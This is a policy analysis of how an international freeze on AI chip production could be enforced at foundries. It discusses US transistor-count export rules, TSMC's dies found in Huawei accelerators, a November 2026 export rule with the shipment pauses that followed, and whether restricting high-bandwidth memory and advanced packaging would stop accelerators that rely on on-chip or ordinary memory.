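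Six hundred dies would matter little for export control but more for a strict freeze. If they were the size of the H100's die, all worked, and the customer could obtain memory and packaging, they would have nearly 40 times the computing power that the MIRI draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities. The customer could also book a place on the next run. A freeze could still permit prototypes, but it would need to limit their total area or computing power across all runs and foundries.

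Foundries also make test chips to check their own processes, and sometimes send them to a packaging company, which returns them. The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted the presumption not to cover these chips. No customer receives them, so this exemption is easy to accept even under a freeze, provided someone confirms that as many chips come back as went out.

The option of counting from the design file includes "both active and passive" transistors, so the dummy transistors in a layout are counted too. The association asked the bureau to leave them out. That would make the count a better guide to what a chip can do, but the foundry would have to check which transistors are connected to anything. The rough method doesn't need this check because it depends only on area.

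The most serious practical objection was that the foundry needs a statement about the "final packaged" chip before the package exists. If the designer is untrusted, the foundry must get this statement from an approved packaging company before shipping it the wafers. At that point the packaging company can describe only the plan, partly from technical details that the foundry has to supply. The association's solution was to let foundries ship to approved packaging companies without a statement.

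If a freeze adopted that solution, the foundry would make and ship the wafers before anyone had checked the package. The freeze could instead require the packaging company to describe the planned package before production and confirm it after assembly. An inspector could compare the number of dies received with the number of packages and rejects. If a customer changed the plan from one die per package to two, there would be half as many packages as expected.

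The association also made two smaller comments about which companies to trust. The rule allowed companies that only test chips to apply for approval, but the association pointed out that they cannot confirm a transistor count, because only the firm that assembles the package sees all the dies. It also wanted an approved company's status to extend to its subsidiaries, including packaging plants in embargoed countries, with the parent company vouching for them. Under export controls, this depends on trusting the parent company. In an international freeze, the plant's own government might also pressure its managers.

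### A list of trusted customers

The first way to overcome the presumption makes most of the counting unnecessary. A large laptop processor, a server processor and two gaming cards in the table fail the count, but Apple, Intel and Nvidia are all approved designers and can each provide a data sheet instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that Taiwan and the partner countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most orders could continue without a licence. It estimated that the whole rule would produce only 375 extra licence applications a year.

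The list has little to do with what kind of chip a company makes. It includes Boeing, Nokia, Sony and Block, a payments company that also designs bitcoin-mining chips. At least a dozen of the 33 companies design data-centre AI accelerators or help others design them, among them Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Microsoft and Meta. The agencies that chose the 33 looked at compliance records, buying history, the location of headquarters and the ability to prevent diversion. The application process is meant for designers that plan to make 3A090.a chips.

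An approved designer also does not have to deny that a chip is an accelerator. The rule tied two licence exceptions to approved or authorised status, and one of them lets companies outside the embargoed countries and Macau receive 3A090.a chips to develop or manufacture products. Nvidia can therefore tell TSMC truthfully that a die is for an AI accelerator and still have it made. The rule separates customers who might be acting for China from customers who probably are not. But under a freeze, many of the companies on the approved list would be the ones whose designs most need checking.

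Authorised designers get more scrutiny than approved ones. For each one, the foundry must complete a 21-question form and send it to the bureau with its quarterly report. The questions cover whether the company lacks a website, whether its telephone code matches its address, and whether public records contradict its account of its business. They also cover whether it shares senior managers with a sanctioned company, whether a freight forwarder is the final destination, and whether the customer is paying more than the market price. Any "yes" the foundry cannot explain is a warning sign that it must investigate before going ahead.

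These questions are good for exposing shell companies. AMD would pass them easily, and so would an honest start-up with an accelerator design, because only a few concern the product. Those few cover whether the stated use fits the customer's business, whether the order is too large for a company of its size, and whether the customer has refused to say who will use the chips. Under a freeze, they would become the most useful questions on the form. For example, a company that claimed to make doorbell cameras would have to explain why it had ordered 500-square-millimetre dies at 3 nanometres.

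Companies may not ask such questions well. *The Semiconductor Industry and Regulatory Compliance*, an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier and two co-authors on the blog Schneier on Security, argues that chip firms have put revenue ahead of compliance, whereas large banks employ thousands of people to check customers because they expect heavy fines. It adds that the bureau lacks the people, technology and money to enforce all of its controls. The essay is an opinion piece, and much of its evidence concerns chips found in Russian weapons, which usually pass through distributors. A few foundries with several hundred customers are easier to supervise than distributors. But foundries earn their revenue from volume, and one that examines an order too closely may lose it.

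### What a freeze could keep

The transistor count would be most useful for deciding which designs nobody needs to read. A foundry could calculate it at tape-out, before making any wafers, because the die's area and node are already fixed. If the authority set the limit at 10 billion transistors by the rough method, chips with up to about 110 square millimetres of logic at 7 nanometres, or 46 at 3 nanometres, would need only a statement about the package. That would cover many chips for cameras, watches, radios and household devices. Flagship phone processors would exceed the limit, but they come from a few companies and are easy to recognise from the design file. Reviewers could then spend their time on large dies and large orders.

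Even as a filter, the count has a weakness that performance density does not, because it limits the size of a chip but not how much computing power a factory produces. A wafer holds about 280 of the 215-square-millimetre accelerators described above, with a combined TPP of nearly 1.2 million. A wafer of H100s holds about 60 dies, with a combined TPP of about 950,000. The small dies waste less space at the wafer's edge, so the factory would produce somewhat more computing power per wafer while keeping each chip under the 30-billion limit. Buyers would need more packages, memory and links to use it, which would raise the cost. An authority that relied on the count would therefore also have to track how many wafers each small design used, and read the design once the total became large.

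The rising limits would also need reconsidering. The increase to 35 and then 40 billion transistors allows for growth in ordinary chips, and the ban on HBM is meant to keep accelerators from taking advantage of it, but the ban does not exclude all of them. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre accelerator, has the same die as the RTX 4070 and uses ordinary graphics memory. Nvidia lists 35.8 billion transistors for that die, so by an exact count it would be under the limit from 2029, although the L4's TPP and density put it in the upper tier. A freeze could raise the limit for a named product after a review of its design, instead of raising it for everyone.

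Designers' statements could still be used, but only as claims for someone else to check. An authority could build on the existing application for approved status. Applicants must list the advanced chips they expect to design, with their performance and intended uses, keep records, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. They must also report material changes, and the bureau can suspend or revoke their status. The government approved the 33 original companies through its own assessment. Under a freeze, Nvidia and the others would have to file the same information for every advanced product.

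A freeze would also have to apply the rule's duties to manufacturing, not just exports, wherever the foundry and the customer are. A foundry in Arizona that sends wafers to a packaging plant in Texas exports nothing, so the presumption does not apply.

If governments had to impose a freeze within weeks, before anyone had built tools to read designs, they could apply the 30-billion limit to every customer and suspend the exemption for trusted designers. Foundries already know how to do the calculation. Most phone processors, smaller chips, and nearly everything at 16 nanometres would stay in production. Production of the H100 and its successors would stop. So would production of most server processors, larger laptop chips, and mid-range and high-end gaming cards, until reviewers had cleared each one. Designers of small accelerators could carry on, but a new one takes at least a year to design,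 so the authority would have about that long to start reading design files.

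## What happened when foundries had to tell the chips apart?

Two cases from the US export controls relate to the two kinds of error. In 2024, a laboratory found that TSMC had made dies for Huawei's AI accelerators, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. In November 2026, TSMC and Samsung stopped shipping some chips to Chinese customers because a new US rule had removed the checks used to clear them. That rule covers phone, television and car chips as well as accelerators.

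### TSMC's dies in Huawei's accelerators

Huawei sells its accelerators under the name Ascend. TSMC made the original Ascend 910, and says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, when tighter US rules took effect. Huawei turned to SMIC, China's largest foundry. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to analyse them, opened a newer model, the Ascend 910B, and found a die that TSMC had made.

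According to Reuters, TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its finding, and TSMC told the US government. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove it.

The first estimates of how much Huawei had obtained from TSMC were low. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that Huawei had obtained thousands of leading-edge wafers through Sophgo, Bitmain and other established Chinese design firms. They blamed TSMC for weak checks of end customers, but considered the volume small compared with the tens of thousands of wafers that SMIC had made for Huawei. In March 2025 CSIS estimated the number of TSMC dies at more than two million.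 A month later Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that it was nearly three million.

Those figures imply far more than a few thousand wafers. Huawei gave the main die of the original Ascend 910 as 456 square millimetres, and a wafer holds about 120 dies of that size. Two to three million dies would take roughly 16,000 to 25,000 wafers before allowing for defects, and more if the newer die was larger. Published speeds for the 910B run from about 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second, depending on the version, for a TPP of 4,480 to 6,400. In raw arithmetic speed, the dies would equal between half a million and 1.2 million H100s. Defective dies and Huawei's less mature software would reduce the usable computing power, but this is still the largest known case of a foundry passing chips it should have refused.

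### What TSMC had in front of it

TSMC had the layout, the number of wafers and the name of the customer, Sophgo, but apparently did not know that the dies would go to Huawei. The type of product would not have revealed this, because Sophgo designs AI chips itself and had a plausible reason to order an accelerator. The size of the order was a better clue, since few start-ups need millions of large dies at 7 nanometres. A foundry could have asked where Sophgo's customers were and which servers contained its products.

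TSMC could also have seen a problem without discovering Huawei's role. The largest estimate of the 910B's die area is about 665 square millimetres, for the version that SMIC makes. Even that area and the lowest published speed give a performance density of about 6.7, still above the upper-tier limit of 5.92. From late 2023, the die therefore needed an export licence for any customer in China. Heim similarly told Reuters that TSMC should not have made a chip of this design for a company headquartered in China. But foundries were allowed at the time to rely on their customers' performance figures, and a customer acting for Huawei had a strong reason to understate them.

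The Financial Times reported in October 2024 that TSMC had approached the US Commerce Department after a customer ordered a chip resembling the 910B. If that is right, someone at TSMC could recognise the design, at least once there was a reason to look. TSMC had also made the original Ascend 910, so it probably still had the layout of a closely related chip. Software can search two layouts for shared blocks, and Huawei's engineers probably reused some. The search would have used one customer's confidential file to examine another's, so a foundry would need legal authority for it and probably an outside reviewer.

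In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below to Chinese customers. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, and introduced a presumption that every advanced logic chip is subject to export controls. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal sales, so a $1 billion fine would imply sales of at least $500 million. A fine of that size would be only about 1% of TSMC's 2024 revenue of $90 billion.

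None of this recovered the dies, because a late finding can stop the next order but the buyer keeps the dies it already has. A year after the first teardown, TechInsights found TSMC dies in the Ascend 910C, which puts two of them in one package. TSMC said the dies appeared to date from before the original discovery.

Under a freeze, discovery could take even longer. TechInsights could get a 910B because Huawei was selling it openly as a Chinese alternative to Nvidia. An organisation breaking a worldwide ban would keep its accelerators in its own data centre, so no laboratory would get a sample. The authority would have to catch the design before production, or notice that the number of dies leaving the factory did not match the number in products on sale.

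The case is also less discouraging for a freeze than it looks. Sophgo did not have to disguise the die as a phone processor, because a Chinese company could legally order an AI chip that stayed under the limits. TSMC probably knew it was making an accelerator, but failed to establish how fast it was and who would get it. Under a selective freeze, knowing that the chip was an accelerator would have been enough to refuse the order. However, designers would try to disguise their accelerators under a freeze, and the case does not show whether a foundry could recognise a disguised one.

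### What the November 2026 rule closed

Under the presumption of January 2025, Chinese designers could avoid a licence only through a transistor count. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew that option in an interim final rule filed on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. According to a BIS press release (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. The release is about Chinese companies renting computing power in foreign data centres. The rule has four main parts, in this order: data-centre access, a new licence requirement for five countries, the change for foundries, and the repeal of an older rule on AI exports.

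The rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI". In a footnote, the Bureau of Industry and Security attributes this to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence". An "SI semiconductor" is the same controlled AI chip as before. The term does not refer to AI that far exceeds people, as "superintelligence" does in MIRI's draft treaty.

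The Korean trade press article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains that the rule closes both routes that relied on a transistor count, one through the foundry's own statement and the other through the approved packaging company's. The rule leaves only the route through a trusted designer's data sheet.

The closure depends on where the designer is or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. It covers places in US export-control groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia. It also covers Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers to have a higher than normal risk of passing chips on to forbidden buyers.

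| Designer | Trusted designer's data sheet | Foundry's own statement | Packaging company's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland Chinese company, or its subsidiary abroad | no mainland company is on the list | closed | closed |
| Company from one of the five added countries | only if it qualifies as a trusted designer | closed | closed |
| Taiwanese or Japanese company with no parent in a listed place | open if approved or authorised | open | open |

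A designer with no open route needs an export licence or has to use an older process. Small companies are the most affected because, as 이 notes, the designers that had used the counting routes were mainly small and medium-sized firms without trusted status. A Singaporean company that makes hearing-aid chips on a 16-nanometre process now has to apply for trusted status or a licence, even if its chip has a hundredth of the permitted number of transistors. Packaging companies lose business too. Six of the 24 on the approved list are Korean, including Samsung and the smaller firms Nepes and SFA Semiconductor.

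The bureau says it made the change to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. It does not cite errors in the transistor count. According to the Korean article, the targets are Chinese-funded front companies in South-East Asia that keep each chip's transistor count under the limit and have AI chips made in Korea or Taiwan. That explanation involves both who owns the customer and a weakness in the count, since a small accelerator can honestly come in under the limit. The bureau could have addressed the weakness by lowering the limit or requiring someone to examine the design. Instead, it stopped accepting the count from customers it distrusts and still accepts it from others.

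### The pause in shipments

Foundries reacted at once. On 20 November, DIGITIMES's *美國商務部禁令生效 台積電、三星同步暫停對中客戶出貨部分晶片* (2026) relayed reports that TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers they would suspend shipments of some processors while they applied for US licences. The Financial Times had first reported this the day before. 박's Korean summary of the Financial Times article, *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (2026), names two of Samsung's customers, Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's parent company ByteDance. Some shipments to both companies continued, and the scale of the pause was unconfirmed.

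*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on two people familiar with the matter, describes TSMC's instructions to halt affected work at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a licence. Chinese designers can generally still use the 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips have no HBM and need no advanced packaging. TSMC told Reuters that it would comply with the new regulations as applicable and did not comment on market rumours.

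The condition about HBM and packaging is broader than the presumption, which does not cover chips made entirely with the older, planar transistors of those nodes. TSMC seems to have added it as a precaution, and it covers the gap that the density formula leaves for planar chips. A designer who tried to build an accelerator from many 28-nanometre dies would need advanced packaging to join them closely, which TSMC's guidance would rule out. The condition would affect few ordinary customers, since few chips at 28 nanometres use either technology.

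For many products, 28 nanometres is a poor substitute. TSMC has advertised its 16-nanometre process as about twice as dense as its 28-nanometre one, with around 70% less power use at the same speed. A television chip of 60 square millimetres would grow to about 120 and run hotter, and its designer would first have to produce a new layout. A flagship phone processor could not make the move. The Xring O1, which the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi introduced in 2025, has 19 billion transistors on 109 square millimetres at 3 nanometres. At 28 nanometres, that many transistors would take around 1,300 square millimetres, about one and a half times the area a lithography machine can expose at once. Xiaomi has continued to invest in such chips, and AsiaOne's *Xiaomi launches new Xring chip, partners with TSMC for production, sources say* (2026) reported the launch of a successor, the Xring O3, three months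 before the rule.

Cars and household electronics depend heavily on the 16- and 14-nanometre nodes, which are about a decade old. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, lists phone, television and car chips among those under threat. Morales also says the rule ends foundries' reliance on their customers' performance figures. This is accurate for Chinese designers but too broad overall, because a data sheet from Nvidia or Apple still counts.

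The hold also affected non-Chinese companies. InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Nikkei Asia report, says TSMC was delaying some orders from Chinese and foreign designers while it checked whether they complied. Having few transistors or no HBM no longer guaranteed a chip's release. As of 23 November, future shipments depended on those checks, and the United States had not banned the chips outright.

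An industry source told the Financial Times that the US government would probably license consumer phone chips, but that the wait could disrupt production considerably. The rule gave little time to prepare. An advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the factory, so on 19 November TSMC and Samsung were still processing wafers that customers had ordered under the old rules. Morrison Foerster mentions a 30-day grace period, but only for certain shipments already on their way. A freeze that began as suddenly would leave factories with thousands of unfinished wafers, and governments would need to decide in advance whether to let foundries finish them. The rule may still change, since the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

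### Whether the checks had failed

Difficulty in telling a phone processor from an accelerator did not cause the pause. Xiaomi's Xring O1 has an AI array that performs 44 trillion operations a second, which at 8 bits gives a TPP of about 350. The lowest export limit is 1,600. Its transistor count is 11 billion below the limit, and even the rough method's estimate of about 24 billion is under it. Horizon Robotics, a Chinese designer of driver-assistance chips, introduced its Journey 5 in 2021. TSMC makes it at 16 nanometres, and at 128 trillion operations a second it has a TPP of about 1,000. Chips like these could have passed every technical test in the earlier rules, but they now need licences because of who designed them.

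According to The Straits Times, before the rule TSMC could check the computing power and other technical characteristics of certain Chinese designs to decide whether they fell outside the US controls, but it can no longer rely on this for the affected customers. For almost 22 months from the end of January 2025, TSMC therefore helped sort distrusted customers' advanced chips while production continued, which is the closest thing so far to a trial of a selective freeze.

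TSMC has not published its methods or results, so how much it examined is uncertain. The published rule accepted a transistor count for these customers, but not a foundry's own estimate of performance. Reuters's sources may have meant the count when they spoke of computing power. The Financial Times, as 박 summarises it, describes the old route as a confirmation by independent packaging and testing companies, which also fits the count. But TSMC had just been caught making Huawei's dies and had good reason to be careful, so it may have gone further than the rule required and estimated performance from the design. In that case it would already have a version of the tool that a freeze needs.

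The results are just as hard to judge. A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, though Reuters could not verify the terms of that access. They may have been ordering chips for other purposes, ordering accelerators slow enough to be legal, or using the weakness in the transistor count. At 7 nanometres, the 30-billion-transistor limit allows about 330 square millimetres of logic. A die of that size with the same mix of circuits as Nvidia's A100 would have a TPP of about 2,000 and a performance density of 6.0, just enough to put it in the upper tier of the export restrictions even though it met the transistor limit. If TSMC relied on the count alone, it could have made such chips in good faith.

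The November rule is therefore better evidence of how a government acts when it cannot risk trusting the party supplying the information than evidence that checking is technically impossible. After Sophgo, US officials had reason to think that a Chinese customer might misstate a chip's performance, its packaging or its real owner. A foundry can measure a die itself, but it relies on others to tell it what happens to the die afterwards. Refusing the customer removes that reliance, and under export controls the United States loses little by doing so, because most of the lost products belong to Chinese companies.

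This shortcut would be much more disruptive in a freeze, because governments would have to distrust approved designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Google too. If the authority likewise refused to accept any count from them, it would stop nearly all production at 16 nanometres and below until officials had licensed each product. It would need a way to clear the obvious cases quickly, such as phone processors that reach only a fifth of the lowest performance limit, and it would have to get the figures from someone other than the designer.

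Because TSMC no longer trusts the name on an order, its new instructions require closer scrutiny of a customer's operating locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes. The checks extend to orders through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. They might have exposed Sophgo's connection to Huawei. Under a freeze, no owner could lawfully receive a new accelerator, so checking shareholders would matter less. Packaging and shipping checks would become more important because they would help establish whether dies sold as ordinary processors had been turned into something else after leaving the factory.

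Foundries also have a motive to hold back more chips than the law requires. If TSMC ships a forbidden chip, it risks a fine and its access to American technology, whereas if it wrongly delays a car chip, it loses some revenue and annoys a customer. Its decision to hold some orders from non-Chinese designers is consistent with that motive, although some of those designers may come from the five added countries and so fall under the rule anyway. A freeze with heavy penalties for missed accelerators would probably produce the same caution across all orders. The authority could counter this by setting a deadline for each decision and by protecting a foundry from punishment if it submitted the complete design and the reviewer approved it.

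## Would it be enough to stop high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging?

Governments could also impose a freeze that leaves wafer production alone and instead stops or rations HBM and the advanced packaging that joins it to a processor. Foundries would keep printing every die that customers ordered, and nobody would have to judge from a layout what a die was for. Most of today's frontier accelerators could not be finished. The plan's weakness is that several companies now sell AI chips that need neither HBM nor advanced packaging.

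### How the two are made

To make an HBM stack, a memory maker prints DRAM dies on wafers, grinds the wafers thin, runs thousands of copper connections through the silicon, and stacks the dies on a base die. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives a maximum of 16 memory dies per stack. A stack of the newest generation, HBM4, has 2,048 pins and moves about 2,000 gigabytes a second, while a standard DDR5 server module moves about 51.

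An ordinary circuit board cannot carry that many wires in so small a space. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, explains that TSMC's CoWoS process instead puts the processor and the stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. A die designed for HBM cannot use ordinary memory instead, because the memory circuits along its edges work only with HBM, so a wafer of H100 dies is close to worthless without the stacks.

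A halt at this stage would also take effect sooner than a halt to wafer production. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before its sale, and an advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the factory before that. Stopping packaging would keep the dies in the wafer factory and in storage from becoming accelerators. But stored dies remain usable, and if foundries kept making them, a country that left the agreement would need only memory and packaging to turn its stock into accelerators.

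### Why running a model depends on memory

Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use a standard formula for the speed a chip can reach:

operations per second = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

When a model with 16-bit weights generates text for one user, the chip reads two bytes for each weight and performs two operations with it, or one operation per byte. An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it can perform at most 3.35 trillion operations a second on this task, a third of 1% of its peak. It would need about 295 operations per byte to reach that peak.

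Long texts make this worse. The model stores values for every token so far, called the key-value cache, and rereads them to write the next token. Patel and Singh calculate that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 has 140 gigabytes of weights and, for a text of 128,000 tokens, 42.9 gigabytes of cache. The chip reads all 183 gigabytes for each new token. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, eight HBM4 stacks supply 13,100 gigabytes a second, enough for about 72 tokens a second. Twelve DDR5 modules, usually the most a large server processor has channels for, supply 612 gigabytes a second, enough for just over three tokens a second. Matching the HBM would take 257 modules, which would draw about 3,100 watts, compared with 320 for the HBM.

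Serving several users at once helps less than it would with short texts, because each user needs a separate cache. With five such users, the eight stacks could deliver about 185 tokens a second in total, only two and a half times the rate for one user.

Training depends less on memory speed than running models does, because the chip reuses each weight thousands of times. Training still needs plenty of memory to hold intermediate results, and some of its steps need fast memory because they do little arithmetic per byte, but losing HBM would probably hurt running models more. This is a drawback for a freeze meant mainly to prevent the training of more capable models.

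### Who makes them, and who else needs them

Three companies make almost all HBM. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK Hynix had 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. China's CXMT does not appear in the HBM figures, but its share of all DRAM rose from 4% to 10% in a year. Huawei announced in 2025 that its next accelerators would use HBM of its own design. China could therefore get around a freeze that covered only the three large makers.

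Packaging is less concentrated than it was, though Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC at comparable scale or yield. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relays an estimate that TSMC's capacity would reach 120,000 to 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2026 and that outside packaging companies would add 50,000 to 60,000. Inspectors would have to cover those companies too.

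AI chips use nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates in its methodology that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90% of the world's HBM by value and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 10% of leading-edge logic wafers. Its earlier estimate of the logic share was 12%. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than the four companies combined. The remaining tenth or so of HBM and CoWoS includes other companies' AI chips and idle capacity, so non-AI products use even less than that.

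Those other products are specialised. Fujitsu's A64FX processor, used in the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, has HBM. So do some of Cisco's router chips, Intel's Xeon Max server processors and some reprogrammable chips for instruments and telecoms. AMD put HBM on a few gaming cards until 2019, then went back to ordinary graphics memory. Ma and Patterson call HBM "infeasible" in mobile devices. Almost no cars use it either, though SK Hynix said in 2024 that it supplied HBM for Waymo's driverless cars. Nvidia's Thor car computer uses the same kind of memory as a phone.

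A ban on "advanced packaging" without further definition would also stop chips for phones, laptops and servers. Since 2016 TSMC has packaged Apple's phone processors with a method called InFO, which it counts among its advanced packaging technologies. Intel's Core Ultra laptop chips sit on a silicon base, and small silicon bridges join the two dies of its Xeon 8592+ server chip. A workable rule would have to name the combination of a logic die with stacked memory, and perhaps limit the total logic area in one package.

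Rationing would spare most of the specialised users. The supercomputer Fugaku has about 159,000 processors with four memory stacks each, or roughly 640,000 stacks. Epoch AI cites an estimate that Samsung shipped about seven million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, so a machine like Fugaku would need less than a tenth of that month's deliveries. But many newer scientific machines use the same accelerators as AI companies, and the authority would have to decide whether to supply them. It should also count bandwidth instead of stacks, because one HBM4 stack has two and a half times the bandwidth of an HBM3 stack from 2022.

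Chinese companies bought the December shipments ahead of US controls that took effect at the end of that month. At four stacks per chip, as in Huawei's Ascend 910B, they bought enough memory for 1.75 million accelerators. A freeze announced in advance would set off the same rush everywhere, so it would have to cover existing stockpiles as well as production.

Ordinary buyers of memory could benefit from a halt to HBM production. S&P Global (2026) reports that memory makers are moving capacity from conventional DRAM to HBM, and that analysts expected SK Hynix's average price for conventional DRAM to rise 265% in 2026. A halt would free some of that capacity for phones and PCs, but also for AI chips that use ordinary memory.

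### Accelerators that keep data on the chip

The clearest gap in such a ban is a chip that Nvidia already sells. In December 2025, Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire most of its staff. Groq's first accelerator had no DRAM beside it. *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) describes the chip that resulted from the deal, the LP30. It is a single die near the largest printable size, which Samsung makes at 4 nanometres. It has 500 megabytes of on-chip memory and no HBM, and it does not need advanced packaging. It performs 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 9,600, twice the upper export limit.

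Nvidia lists the on-chip memory's speed as 150,000 gigabytes a second, nearly 19 times that of a B200's HBM. But the memory is small, so a 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits would fill 140 of these chips. Nvidia sells them in racks of 256, with 128 gigabytes of on-chip memory in total. A rack can do about as much raw arithmetic as 155 H100s, nearly ten times what the MIRI draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities.

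The chip went into full production in August 2026. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* reports that the system generated 3,400 tokens a second running Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open model, on texts of 100,000 tokens. That was four times the speed of the nearest rival, but Nvidia's figure came from a private test system, while the rivals' figures came from services open to customers.

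Patel, Xie and Nishball consider Groq chips uneconomical for serving many users when used alone. Nvidia pairs them with GPUs. In each layer of the model, the GPUs handle attention, which reads the cache. The Groq chips handle the feed-forward step, which needs only the weights. The GPUs can then use their HBM for the cache and serve more users. Under a freeze, new Groq chips could raise the output of the HBM accelerators that companies already own.

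Cerebras takes on-chip memory further by leaving the wafer whole. Its WSE-3, which TSMC makes at 5 nanometres, has 44 gigabytes of memory and performs 15,600 trillion 16-bit operations a second (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026, *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*). That gives a single piece of silicon a TPP of 250,000, just under that of 16 H100s. Cerebras advertises eight times as many operations a second because it counts multiplications by zero that the chip can skip.

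The wafer generates text quickly but is poorly suited to large models. Data can move on and off it at only 150 gigabytes a second, so the weights have to stay on it. Xie and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek V4, with 1.6 trillion weights, would need 24 systems, which together have about one terabyte of memory. For the same money, a customer could buy five Nvidia racks with 20 terabytes of HBM each and serve far more people.

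A halt to high-bandwidth memory would not affect OpenAI's order for 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity from 2026 to 2028. At 25 kilowatts per wafer, the order comes to at most 30,000 wafers, which could do about as much raw arithmetic as 475,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the world made about 3.8 million wafers at 3 and 5 nanometres in 2025, so the whole order would use less than 1% of that year's output.

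### Accelerators with ordinary memory

Other designs use the types of memory found in gaming cards or phones. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 server card, released in 2025, has 96 gigabytes of graphics memory and a TPP of about 8,000, half that of an H100. Qualcomm's AI200 card has 768 gigabytes of phone-type memory, according to the company's *AI200* page, and Qualcomm sells it for running models of up to 10 trillion weights. Qualcomm lists a bandwidth of 414,000 gigabytes a second for a full rack, which seems high for this type of memory. At Ma and Patterson's figure of 51 gigabytes a second for a 16-gigabyte module, the rack's 38.6 terabytes would supply about 123,000 gigabytes a second, which would still equal the memory bandwidth of 37 H100s.

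The most relevant design for training is Nvidia's shelved Rubin CPX, which was meant to specialise in reading long prompts. That work, like training, depends mainly on arithmetic. Lockwood lists 128 gigabytes of graphics memory and 30,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which probably includes operations the chip skips because they involve zeros. Halving the figure to exclude them gives a TPP of about 60,000, nearly four times the H100's. Nvidia had planned to release the chip at the end of 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reported in March that it was no longer on the roadmap and suggested that the Groq chips had replaced it. If much of the design work is done, Nvidia could bring the chip back within months of a freeze.

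There is little evidence on training without HBM. Eclipse, an investor in Cerebras, says that Cerebras and its partner G42 used Cerebras systems to train Jais, a family of Arabic-language models much smaller than frontier models. The narrow connection at the wafer's edge matters less in training than in generating text. Moving the 140 gigabytes of Llama 3's weights onto the wafer takes about 0.9 seconds, and the wafer could do one forward pass over roughly 100,000 tokens in that time. Training batches often contain millions of tokens, so the wafer's arithmetic units could stay busy, but the intermediate results for that many tokens would not fit in its 44 gigabytes of memory.

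Chips that are good only at running models also contribute to training. Companies now improve models partly by having them attempt millions of problems and rewarding the successful attempts, and most of that work is generating the attempts. New Groq or Cerebras systems could do this while existing GPUs updated the weights.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists inference-only chips among the tools that governments should start developing early. The Groq chip resembles one, but Krueger's "hardwired pause" would require chips that run only approved models, and nothing restricts the Groq chip in this way.

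### How quickly designers would switch

Designers would have strong reasons to switch to chips without HBM, and some buyers already have. According to Epoch AI, HBM rose to 63% of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025, while logic dies accounted for only 13% to 14%. Converge Digest reports that Cerebras presents not needing HBM as a supply advantage. Patel, Xie and Nishball make the same point about the LP30, which adds to Nvidia's output without using its allotments of HBM or TSMC wafers. In an open market, HBM accelerators are still cheaper for most work. A freeze would remove them from sale, leaving customers who now find a Groq or Cerebras system too expensive without a better option.

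The LP30, WSE-3 and RTX PRO 6000 are already in production, so their only delay would be the time needed to order more wafers. A new chip would take a year or longer, and might fail. Groq's second generation never reached customers because the links between chips could not run at the advertised speed. Its third generation appeared three months after Nvidia's deal, but Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) points out that most of the development must have come earlier.

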